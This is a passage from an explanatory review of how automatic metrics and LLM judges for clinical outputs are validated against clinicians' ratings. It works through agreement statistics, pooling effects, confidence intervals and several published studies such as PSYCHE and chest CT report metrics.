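In group 1, the model's graphs resembled each clinician's graphs slightly more than the clinicians' graphs resembled each other. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model is therefore "no more divergent from a given clinician than that clinician's colleague". In group 2, the clinicians' graphs resembled each other much more than the model's graphs resembled theirs. The model's similarity to the clinicians was only slightly lower than in group 1, but the similarity between clinicians was much higher, so the favourable result in group 1 is due in large part to two clinicians who drew unusually different graphs.

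Even a clear win on this comparison would be hard to interpret. Suppose one clinician traces a patient's panic attacks to a job loss and another traces them to a childhood illness. A graph that includes both causes shares a cause with each clinician's graph, even though the clinicians' graphs share none with each other. The combined graph might be the best explanation of the three, or it might just list everything the patient mentioned.

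Where a clinician drew a chain from A to B to C, the model often added a direct arrow from A to C. Its graphs averaged 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 in the clinicians' graphs. Experts generally considered the extra links plausible, but a similarity score counts them as differences.

Asking experts to rate the graphs directly did not produce a reliable standard either. Their agreement on six qualities, such as completeness and usefulness, ranged from −0.02 to 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If one expert's reliability were 0.05, even a metric that measured quality without error would be expected to correlate at only 0.22 with that expert's ratings, so a low correlation in such a study would be almost no evidence about the metric's quality.

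Rating forms can also make clinicians appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two psychiatrists both think a safety plan could reasonably be rated adequate or inadequate. If the form allows only one answer, one might choose "adequate" and the other "inadequate" despite having the same opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend taking into account every answer a rater considers reasonable. When they compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the usual single-answer method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. For a causal graph, clinicians could mark each arrow as necessary, acceptable or wrong, so that a metric need not penalise the acceptable ones.

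Some disagreement should not be excused this way. Borgohain and Mariathas compared three kinds of HealthBench question, using labels that physicians had agreed on in a separate process. Raters disagreed in 13.2% of cases when the question involved no uncertainty, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or left out information. Giving raters the full record and a clear question should therefore reduce disagreement, though ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

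### Designs that flatter a metric

Researchers sometimes remove cases on which clinicians disagree. In *POET*, Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) used a language model to suggest eligibility criteria for clinical trials, such as a minimum blood count. Two clinicians compared 200 suggestions with the real criteria and rated the similarity from 0 to 3. The researchers kept only the 145 suggestions to which both clinicians gave the same score. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, matched the clinicians' score on 112 of these (77%). Merging the four scores into two groups, low and high, raised agreement to 88%.

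The judge agreed with the clinicians less often than they agreed with each other. The two clinicians agreed on 145 of the 200 suggestions, or 72.5%. The judge's 77% is 112 of those 145, because Das and colleagues discarded the 55 suggestions on which the clinicians disagreed. On each of those 55, the judge could match at most one clinician. If it always matched one, its average agreement with a clinician across all 200 would be (112 + 27.5) ÷ 200, or about 70%. If it never matched either, the figure would be 56%.

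The discarded cases are usually the hard ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 language models on texts from outside medicine. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with a human was about 0.89 on texts where two people agreed and 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. Shah and colleagues introduced a related problem when they tested each list on the clinician's best and worst notes and rejected 47% of the lists. This filtering is sensible for building a tool, but the remaining lists cannot show how often the scoring model and a clinician disagree.

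When only one clinician rates the outputs, nobody can measure disagreement between clinicians, calculate a ceiling for the metric's correlation, or check whether a second clinician would have reached the same conclusion. Using a single rater does not necessarily raise the correlation, because one person's ratings are noisier than an average. Weak raters cause a different problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that a judge can look good just by outperforming them.

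The metric and the rater are more likely to make the same errors if the rater helped to design the metric. Spearman's formula assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the errors are related, *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains, they can raise a correlation as well as lower it. A psychiatrist who wrote a scoring guide that overvalues insight will probably overvalue insight when rating, and the shared mistake will count as agreement.

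*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of this. A senior ophthalmologist wrote reference answers to patients' questions and later rated 640 chatbot answers. An ophthalmology resident and a panel of language models rated the same chatbot answers. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

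| Pair | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models and senior ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Language models and resident | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Senior ophthalmologist and resident | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Of the rules for accuracy, completeness and empathy, only the accuracy rule mentions the reference answer. On accuracy, the language models agreed slightly more with the doctor who wrote the reference than with the resident, which could mean that a shared reference inflates agreement. But the gap on empathy was about as large, so the reference may not be the reason. The models also agreed with the resident on accuracy more than the two doctors agreed with each other.

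Raters who see other scores are no longer independent. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, annotators re-examined the items on which they had disagreed with an LLM judge, with the judge's label and reasoning visible. They accepted many of the labels they had originally contradicted. The paper warns against treating the resulting agreement as independent.

Seeing colleagues' scores has a similar effect. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) discusses SummEval, a collection of 1,600 computer-written news summaries that three experts rated twice. In the second round, the experts could see one another's earlier scores, and a standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the rise may come from corrected mistakes, but the Spearman-Brown formula doesn't apply to ratings that people have adjusted to match each other's.

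### Designing a rating panel

The most important decision is who rates. Five crowdworkers also rated the SummEval summaries, and Narayanan compared both panels with the same LLM judge. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Both panels were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers on coherence), so the crowdworkers were consistently rating something different from what the experts were rating. The crowdworkers' scores also hardly differed between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. High reliability therefore does not show that a panel has the right raters, and a clinic that wants to replace psychiatrists' ratings needs psychiatrists on its panel.

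The panel should not include anyone who wrote the references, criteria or weights. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, used a similar separation. Its physicians wrote comparison answers for different cases from those used to check its judges, so that earlier exposure to the scoring criteria could not influence the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two independent groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions and tested its judge against each group, which shows whether a result depends on who is on the panel.

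Raters should work alone and not know which system wrote an output or what score the metric gave it. Removing the system's name may not be enough, because language models have recognisable habits. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* also removed stock opening and closing phrases and lists of references from chatbots' advice on bone stress injuries before five experts rated it.

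Not every clinician has to rate every output. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had many physicians rate a core set and added extra ratings where they were most useful. Giving each rater a separate batch is riskier, since a batch can score low just because its rater was strict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the ideal number of raters for one collection of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20 when each batch had a different set of raters.

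Researchers should publish every original rating, including those on disputed cases. If a senior clinician later settles the disputes, those decisions should go in a separate column. It also helps to have each clinician rate some outputs twice, weeks apart, because this separates a clinician's own inconsistency from differences of opinion between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no HealthBench physician saw the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined slides they had called atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

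It is feasible to have a panel of three physicians each rate 50 summaries. Croxford and colleagues' physicians needed 10 minutes per summary, and at that rate the ratings would take 25 hours in total. Having each physician rate 10 of the summaries a second time would add five hours.

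## What do correlation and agreement statistics show, and what can they hide?

Once a panel of clinicians has rated the outputs, a developer has to summarise how well the metric's scores match the ratings. The usual statistics measure different aspects of that match, so a metric can do well on one and badly on another. All of them also depend on which outputs were rated.

### One small table of scores

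Suppose a clinician and an LLM judge each rate eight records from 1 to 6.

| Record | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For each record, we subtract the clinician's average (3) from the clinician's score and the judge's average (3.5) from the judge's score, then multiply the two differences. These products add up to 8. To keep r between −1 and 1, we divide this total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences (12 and 10). Here r is 8 ÷ √(12 × 10), or 0.73.

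Spearman's rho, which is 0.75 here, applies the same formula to ranks, with tied records sharing an average rank. It depends only on order, so a judge that ranks every record correctly gets a perfect rho even if its scores bunch together at the top of the scale.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently two raters order pairs of records. The clinician and the judge put 18 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 3 in opposite orders. In the other 7, one of them gave both records the same score. The simplest version of tau is (18 − 3) ÷ 28, or 0.54. A common version, tau-b, adjusts for ties and gives 0.61.

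The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms, so an ICC is hard to interpret if a paper doesn't name the form. The consistency form, which is 0.73 here, ignores a constant gap between raters, while the absolute-agreement form, which is 0.70, treats that gap as error. A consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, *Intraclass correlation*, 2019).

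Researchers also have to choose between reporting the ICC for a single rating and for an average of ratings. For these records, using the average raises absolute agreement from 0.70 to 0.82. But the higher figure applies to the average of the clinician's and the judge's scores, which won't be available if the judge later works alone.

Weighted kappa compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled the judge's scores among the records. The usual version squares the gaps, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The average squared gap is 1 before shuffling and 3 after, which gives a weighted kappa of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Unweighted kappa, which counts every mismatch equally, is only 0.20 because the two raters gave the same score to just three records.

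The mean absolute error, or the average size of the gap, is 0.75 points here. Bland-Altman limits describe the spread of the differences. The judge scores 0.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.93, so the limits are 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.93, or −1.3 to 2.3. About 95% of differences should fall between these limits if they follow a bell curve, but whole-number ratings on eight records fit that assumption only roughly.

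The last column of the next table shows what happens if the judge gives every record one point more.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Original scores | One point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Do the scores follow a straight line? | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Spearman's rho | Do the two raters rank the records alike? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kendall's tau-b | How consistently do they order pairs? | 0.61 | 0.61 |
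| ICC, consistency | Do the scores match apart from a constant gap? | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Do the scores themselves match? | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa | How much closer are the scores than chance? | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute error | How large is the typical gap? | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Bland-Altman limits | Where do most of the gaps lie? | −1.3 to 2.3 | −0.3 to 3.3 |

According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, researchers usually choose a statistic by the type of score, using kappa or an ICC for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson or Spearman for continuous scores. The intended use matters at least as much. The first four statistics are enough if the metric will only rank records, but rejecting records below a fixed score requires the last four.

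Bland and Altman (1986) argued against relying on correlation in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94, but the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to 76 litres per minute, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use. They recommended deciding in advance how large a difference is tolerable.

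They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. In the example, a plot would show that the judge's largest error is on record A, which the clinician rated worst. The average gap of half a point does not show this. The method needs both scores in the same units, so it cannot compare a GREEN score between 0 and 1 with a radiologist's rating from 1 to 5 unless someone first converts one to the other's scale.

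### When almost every record is acceptable

Kappa can be low even when two raters almost always agree. Suppose a clinician and a judge label 100 records.

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician: acceptable | 90 | 4 |
| Clinician: unacceptable | 4 | 2 |

If two raters agree on 92 of 100 records and each uses "acceptable" 94% of the time, their expected agreement by chance is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Kappa can therefore be low despite high agreement when raters use one label most of the time. This effect explains why experts in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) agreed more often on one question than on another (76.5% against 58.1%) but had a lower kappa on it (0.22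 against 0.35).

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on difficult records, and that few records are difficult when one label dominates. For two labels, the estimated chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 11.3%. The coefficient for the same 100 records is therefore (0.920 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

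The judge looks poor by one coefficient and excellent by Gwet's, which better reflects how often the two raters agree. But the judge caught only two of the six unacceptable records, which readers could not work out from either coefficient. A developer who wants the judge to catch bad records should publish the four counts behind the coefficients.

### Pooling different systems

Many validation studies pool the outputs of several systems and calculate a single correlation, which can be high even when the metric cannot distinguish good records from bad ones.

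Suppose two chatbots each write 100 records, and a clinician and a metric both score every record. One chatbot is much better, and its average on both scores is higher by d standard deviations, measured within one chatbot's records. Within each chatbot's records, the two scores are unrelated.

To find the pooled correlation, set the variance within each chatbot to 1. The two chatbots' averages lie d/2 above and d/2 below the overall average, so the gap between them adds d²/4 to the variance of each score. It also adds d²/4 to the covariance, which is the average product of the two scores' distances from their averages. Nothing else contributes to the covariance, because the scores are unrelated within each chatbot. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives:

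pooled r = (d²/4) ÷ (1 + d²/4)

If d is 4 standard deviations, r is 0.80; if d is 2, r is 0.50; and if d is 1, r is 0.20.

If the correlation within each chatbot is w, the numerator becomes w + d²/4. If w is −0.5 and d is 4, the pooled correlation is still 0.70, even though the metric tends to give higher scores to each chatbot's worse records. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, and *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) gives examples from studies of online behaviour.

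Pooling different cases causes the same problem. Machine translation researchers have studied it closely because they have compared metrics with human ratings every year for well over a decade. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), DiIanni and Deutsch examined a deliberately useless metric that reads the English sentence but never the German translation it scores. Its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for BLEU, a widely used measure of overlapping phrases. The useless metric had learned which sentences are hard to translate. It gave every translation of the same sentence the same score, so its correlation among those translations was 0. A clinical judge could achieve an equally good pooled correlation by reading only the patient's history and giving low scores to outputs for complicated patients.

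Researchers can group the scores in at least four ways, which Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*:

| Grouping | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One correlation across all outputs | Do the scores match across all systems and cases together? |
| Within case | One correlation per case, then the average | Can the metric tell which system did best for this patient? |
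| Within system | One correlation per system, then the average | Can the metric tell which of a system's outputs are worst? |
| System level | Average each system's scores, then correlate the averages | Can the metric rank systems? |

The choice of grouping changed which of the 32 metrics ranked highest. Pooled Pearson correlations separated the metrics most clearly and gave the most stable rankings when the researchers split the data in half. But stability is not enough to justify pooling, since the translation metric that doesn't use the translation would also get a stable pooled score.

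DiIanni and Deutsch propose a correlation that keeps the larger sample without comparing scores from different cases. For each case, they subtract one system's score from another's, in both the human ratings and the metric scores. They then correlate the human differences with the metric differences across all cases. The useless metric gets 0 because its differences are all 0, while BLEU stays at 0.15.

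### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

System-level correlations are usually higher than output-level ones, because averaging over many cases cancels much of the noise in individual scores. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites several studies of generated text that found this, and Soni and Demner-Fushman saw the same pattern with 28 systems that answer patients' questions.

In the two-chatbot example, an extreme case, the system-level correlation is 1 because the metric puts the better chatbot first, but the correlation within each chatbot is 0. The metric would help in choosing between these chatbots but not in deciding which records a clinician should check. The correlation of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation across two systems must be 1 or −1 unless they tie on either score.

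The reverse can happen too. A judge that favours one system's writing can have good within-system correlations and still rank the systems wrongly.

Correlation can be used to estimate how many human ratings a metric saves. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), Gao, Sicilia and Shi compare two systems by combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores. The human ratings correct the metric's bias, and the automatic scores reduce the random error. The relevant correlation is between the two systems' difference in human scores and their difference in automatic scores on the same case. Its square is roughly the share of human ratings saved, provided that the unrated cases greatly outnumber the rated ones. A correlation of 0.50 therefore saves about 25% of the ratings, and one of 0.70 saves about 49%, which still leaves clinicians with about half the work.

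### Range, outliers and ties

A narrow range of values lowers correlations between instruments, just as it lowers agreement between clinicians on similar notes. When Bland and Altman split their breathing measurements at 500 litres per minute, the correlation was 0.88 below that value and 0.90 above it, compared with 0.94 overall, although the meters were no less accurate.

A few outliers can have an even larger effect. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined metrics that scored 22 English-to-German translation systems. One metric, YiSi-2, had a system-level correlation with human ratings of 0.92 across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, which made the correlation −0.77. Removing that system changed it to 0.13.

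Correlations calculated from a few systems of similar quality are unstable even without outliers. Among German-to-English translation systems, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups shared three systems.

Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human ratings alone, because a system that stands out only in its metric score may reflect an error in the metric. They measure each system's distance from the median rating, divide it by a typical distance, and remove systems for which the result exceeds 2.5. In a clinical study, an extreme output may be the one that would have harmed a patient, so it makes sense to report the correlation with and without it and to describe the output.

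Ties are common when clinicians use short scales or when most outputs have no errors. In *Ties Matter* (2023), Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that human raters had given the same score to up to 53% of the pairs of translations they compared. They use a small example to show how Kendall's tau can mishandle this:

| | Scores for six outputs | Pairs wrong, out of 15 | Tau-b | Share of pairs right |
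|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Metric 2 gives different scores to four outputs that the human rated equal, but its tau-b is almost the same as metric 1's. The statistic in the last column gives credit when the metric and the human both score two outputs as tied. It is also easier to explain to a clinician than tau. However, metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce an exact tie, so Deutsch and colleagues first choose a threshold and count two scores as equal if they differ by less than that.

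If a metric gives every output in a group the same score, the correlation for that group is undefined, and researchers usually drop the group from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose considerably, largely because the difficult groups had been dropped. The same problem can occur with clinical elements. If every chatbot correctly records a patient's suicidal ideation as high, the within-case correlation for that element is undefined. A study should therefore report how many cases went into each average.

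### How precise is a correlation?

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For Pearson's r, the usual method is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). The interval for z is z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of outputs, and converting both ends back gives the interval for r. The table shows the resulting intervals for a correlation of 0.70.

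| Independent outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

With 20 outputs, a correlation of 0.70 could come from a weak metric or a very good one. The eight records at the start of this comparison have a correlation of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.95. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many outputs.

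Intraclass correlations need confidence intervals as well. Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They apply these labels to the interval, not the estimate. For the eight records, the consistency ICC has an interval of 0.12 to 0.94, which covers all four labels. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects and three raters where possible, and note that no standard value exists for acceptable reliability.

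Fisher's formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but repeated runs on one case are not. Suppose a chatbot interviews 10 simulated patients five times each. If the five runs with a patient always produce the same scores, the 50 rows contain only 10 separate observations. The interval for r = 0.70 should then be 0.13 to 0.92, but a program that treats all 50 rows as independent will give 0.52 to 0.82. Real runs vary somewhat, so the correct interval usually lies between these two. Agreement statistics have the same problem. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) reports a kappa of 0.68 between three radiologists, based on 10 pieces of evidence about a single patient.

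One solution is to average the runs for each patient before calculating anything. Another is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A program draws cases at random from the study, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as the original. Each case keeps all its outputs and ratings. The program then recalculates the correlation and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap also avoids Fisher's assumption that the scores follow a bell curve, which ratings from 1 to 5 seldom do.

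Resampling cases only accounts for the choice of cases, so a developer who wants to know how a metric will behave on new systems has to resample systems too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested this on news summaries in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (2021). They calculated 95% intervals from half of the systems and half of the articles, and checked how often the interval contained the system-level correlation in the remaining systems and articles. In one dataset, intervals from resampling articles alone contained it 68% of the time, and intervals from resampling both contained it 94% of the time. Even a correct interval would contain it only about 83% of the time, because the correlation in the other half is itself noisy, but 68% is still well below that.

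Resampling often gave very wide intervals for a metric's correlation with human judgements. For the 16 systems in SummEval, the interval for one version of ROUGE's system-level Kendall correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84. A correlation in that range means the metric puts between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

### Comparing two metrics on the same cases

Suppose metric X has a correlation of 0.75 with clinicians' ratings and metric Y has one of 0.65, both on the same 50 outputs. Their separate 95% confidence intervals are 0.60 to 0.85 and 0.45 to 0.79. There could still be good evidence that the correlations differ, even though these intervals overlap a great deal, because both come from the same outputs.

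That conclusion may be wrong, because the two correlations share the same cases and the same clinicians' ratings. If the sample contains many easy cases, or a clinician rated some cases carelessly, both correlations tend to move in the same direction, so the difference between them changes less. If X and Y correlate at 0.9 with each other, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the difference, which narrowly favours X. If researchers had tested the metrics on two separate sets of 50 outputs, the interval would be about −0.10 to 0.30, and they could not tell which metric was better.

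A paired bootstrap gives this kind of interval without the formula. It resamples the cases many times, keeping each case's three scores (the clinician's, X's and Y's) together. For each resample, it calculates both correlations and the difference between them. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, that is evidence that one metric correlates more strongly with the clinician's scores.

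An alternative is a permutation test, which puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores on randomly chosen outputs, and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared the methods by calculating ROUGE on only a random part of each summary, which weakened it, and checking how often each test detected the change. The permutation test did so most often. At the system level, with 16 systems, the paired bootstrap and an older test called Williams' test almost never did. So when a study includes only a few systems, a paired bootstrap that finds no difference between two metrics is weak evidence that they are equally good.

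Developers often compare many metrics and keep the one with the highest correlation. With 50 cases and ten similar metrics, the chosen metric's correlation will usually be somewhat too high, because the selection favours metrics that happened to match the clinicians' ratings on those cases by chance. Having clinicians rate a second set of cases, and testing only the chosen metric on it, gives a fairer estimate.

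## How closely do automatic scores follow clinicians?

Published correlations between automatic scores and clinicians' ratings range from slightly below zero to above 0.9. Much of this spread comes from differences in study design, so a correlation means little unless we know who rated what and by which rules. The PSYCHE comparison is a good example because Lee and colleagues published the two scoring rubrics, the chatbots' instructions, and the fixed facts about the simulated patients.

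### Twenty interviews and one psychiatrist

The four chatbots used either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with either basic or guided instructions. The basic instructions told the model to interview a new patient, ask open-ended questions and gather relevant information. The guided instructions added a list of 26 topics to assess, from the chief complaint to homicide risk.

Each chatbot interviewed a simulated patient with depression five times, producing 20 interviews and 20 completed records. Lee and colleagues chose depression because its simulated patients scored an average of 97% in the earlier test with ten psychiatrists, compared with 93% across all seven disorders.

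One psychiatrist then read the transcripts and scored all 20 records without knowing which chatbot had conducted each interview. The psychiatrist compared each answer with their own reading of the interview, not with the patient's hidden record. Suppose the hidden record describes a patient who half-admits being ill but also denies it, and the psychiatrist concludes from the transcript that the patient blames outside events. A chatbot that also answers "blames outside events" gets full marks for insight from the psychiatrist but half marks from the automatic score.

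The correlation between the two totals was 0.8486. If the 20 interviews were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.65 to 0.94.

The same psychiatrist also rated each interview on a separate quality scale. The scale has three parts, each scored from 1 to 5: how well the chatbot opened, structured and closed the interview; how well its questioning encouraged the patient to talk; and whether it collected enough information for a diagnosis. The automatic score correlated with this scale at 0.6367, with an interval of about 0.27 to 0.84.

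Lee and colleagues conclude that the first result "validates the framework's ability to replicate expert judgment". They interpret the second as evidence of convergent validity, meaning that a score correlates with a different measure of something related. They also consider the score robust because the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.94 with other weights.

### How much the two scores had in common

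The psychiatrist's rubric had the same 25 elements and weights as the metric's, and most of the same scoring rules.

| Elements | Points out of 55 | Automatic score | Psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, including suicidal ideation, mood and symptom length | 28 | Fixed rules | The same fixed rules |
| Suicidal plan and suicidal attempt | 10 | Correct or incorrect | Correct only if the chatbot also assessed the matter properly |
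| Thirteen open questions, such as the main stressor | 17 | G-Eval, from 0 to 1 | Correct, partly correct or incorrect |

The two totals could therefore differ if the psychiatrist read the interview differently from the record, graded an open answer differently from G-Eval, or thought the chatbot had not asked about suicide properly. Because the rubric fixed which elements counted and how many points to deduct for an understated risk, a psychiatrist who thought it gave too much weight to homicide risk in depressed patients could not express that in the score.

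The correlation of 0.85 is evidence that a program can apply this rubric much as a psychiatrist would, but only weak evidence that the rubric captures what psychiatrists value in an assessment. The psychiatrist was one of the study's two lead authors and may have shared the assumptions behind the rubric, which could have raised the correlation despite the blinding. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because a chatbot that works through a list of 26 topics is probably easy to recognise.

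The correlation of 0.64 is a better test of the rubric, because the quality scale has its own criteria. We should expect it to be lower, since two of the scale's three parts concern how the interview was conducted, which a completed record doesn't show. The third part alone would be the closest comparison, but Lee and colleagues report only the correlation with the whole scale. A good overall impression of an interview could also have raised both of the psychiatrist's ratings, which would have raised both correlations.

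### Guided and basic chatbots

The guided instructions name every element that the rubric scores, but a chatbot with basic instructions might never ask about past suicide attempts. It then has to guess or answer "I don't know", and it loses five points on both scores unless it guesses correctly. The guided and basic records therefore probably form two separate groups, which can inflate a pooled correlation.

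The earlier formula for two equal groups shows that a gap of 4.7 standard deviations would give a pooled correlation of 0.85 even if the scores were unrelated within each group. If the correlation within each group were 0.5, a gap of 3.0 would give the same result. Lee and colleagues report only the pooled figure, so readers can't tell how well the score separates a chatbot's better records from its worse ones.

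The interval of 0.65 to 0.94 is also too narrow, because each chatbot's five interviews are repeated runs. In the worst case, the study has only four independent observations, and the interval extends from −0.61 to above 0.99.

For patients with depression, the design fixed mood, affect, amount of speech and insight as well as the safety elements, so 33 of the 55 points depended on elements whose correct answers did not change between interviews. Depression was also a favourable choice because the simulated patients with bipolar disorder were less convincing, and a psychiatrist reading their transcripts would probably disagree with the hidden record more often.

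The study does not include a measure of agreement, although one would be easy to calculate because both totals are out of 55. The correlation still rules out some failures, since the two totals would have correlated less strongly if the patients had not conveyed what was in their records or if G-Eval had graded open answers erratically. The correlation also supports using the score to distinguish chatbots that differ as much as these did.

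### CT reports on which metrics disagree

Sharma and colleagues tested metrics on much harder cases. They trained seven systems to write chest CT reports and scored the reports with eight metrics, none of which they had designed. They then put the scores on a common scale and chose the 25 reports from each system whose eight scores differed most. Clinicians rated these 175 reports.

| Metric | What it compares | Spearman correlation with clinicians |
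|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Matched findings and significant errors | 0.70 |
| RadGraph F1 | Entities and relations | 0.53 |
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore | Wording or general meaning | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| CRG | Which abnormalities are present or absent | Negative |

If the 175 reports were independent, the interval for GREEN would be about 0.61 to 0.77. The uncertainty is larger if several systems' reports described the same patients.

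These figures do not estimate how the metrics perform on ordinary reports, because choosing reports on which metrics disagree changes the correlations. As a simplified example, suppose two metrics and a clinician each rate half of 100 reports good and half bad. The metrics agree on 80 reports and disagree on 20, with good and bad ratings equally common in both groups.

| | Reports | Clinician agrees with metric A | Clinician agrees with metric B |
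|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics agree | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Metrics disagree | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| All reports | 100 | 86 | 78 |

When verdicts are evenly split, the correlation is twice the share of matching verdicts minus 1. Across all 100 reports, it is 0.72 for metric A and 0.56 for metric B. On the 20 disputed reports, it is 0.40 for A and −0.40 for B. Selecting only the disputed reports lowered both correlations, widened the gap between them from 0.16 to 0.80, and made metric B, which is fairly good overall, look worse than chance.

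The effect is weaker with eight metrics, because a metric can disagree with some of the others and still agree with most. But it may explain part of CRG's negative result. CRG also correlated negatively with the other metrics, as we would expect if it disagreed with the rest on many of the selected reports. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that CRG uses only labels for abnormalities and misses the details clinicians care about. Both explanations could be true, and a random sample of reports would help to separate them.

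The selection could raise or lower GREEN's correlation. Excluding reports on which all metrics agree removes the easy cases, which should lower it. However, a report is more likely to be selected if one metric gives it an extreme score, and GREEN falls to 0 whenever no findings match. The selected reports may therefore include unusually many very high and very low GREEN scores, and a wider range of scores tends to raise a correlation.

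The ranking of the metrics is more trustworthy than the exact figures because all eight scored the same reports and were compared with the same clinicians' judgements. The ranking is also plausible because the two best metrics check for clinical findings and their details. The study's main weakness is that only two reviewers took part, with a second opinion for ambiguous cases, so it provides little evidence of how far clinicians would have agreed with each other. The report-writing systems were also small and old, and several used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. GREEN might do less well on reports by current systems, whose errors are probably fewer and subtler.

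### The low correlations of 2024

The group that later built the 22-second judge for record summaries had earlier found almost no relationship between automatic metrics and human ratings. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024), Croxford, Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 parts of 186 hospital progress notes and asked for the most likely diagnoses, and it produced 768. Two senior physicians and two other medical professionals developed a shared method for rating them, working through their differences until their kappa reached at least 0.70. The ratings covered whether each diagnosis was plausible and specific, and whether the list left anything out.

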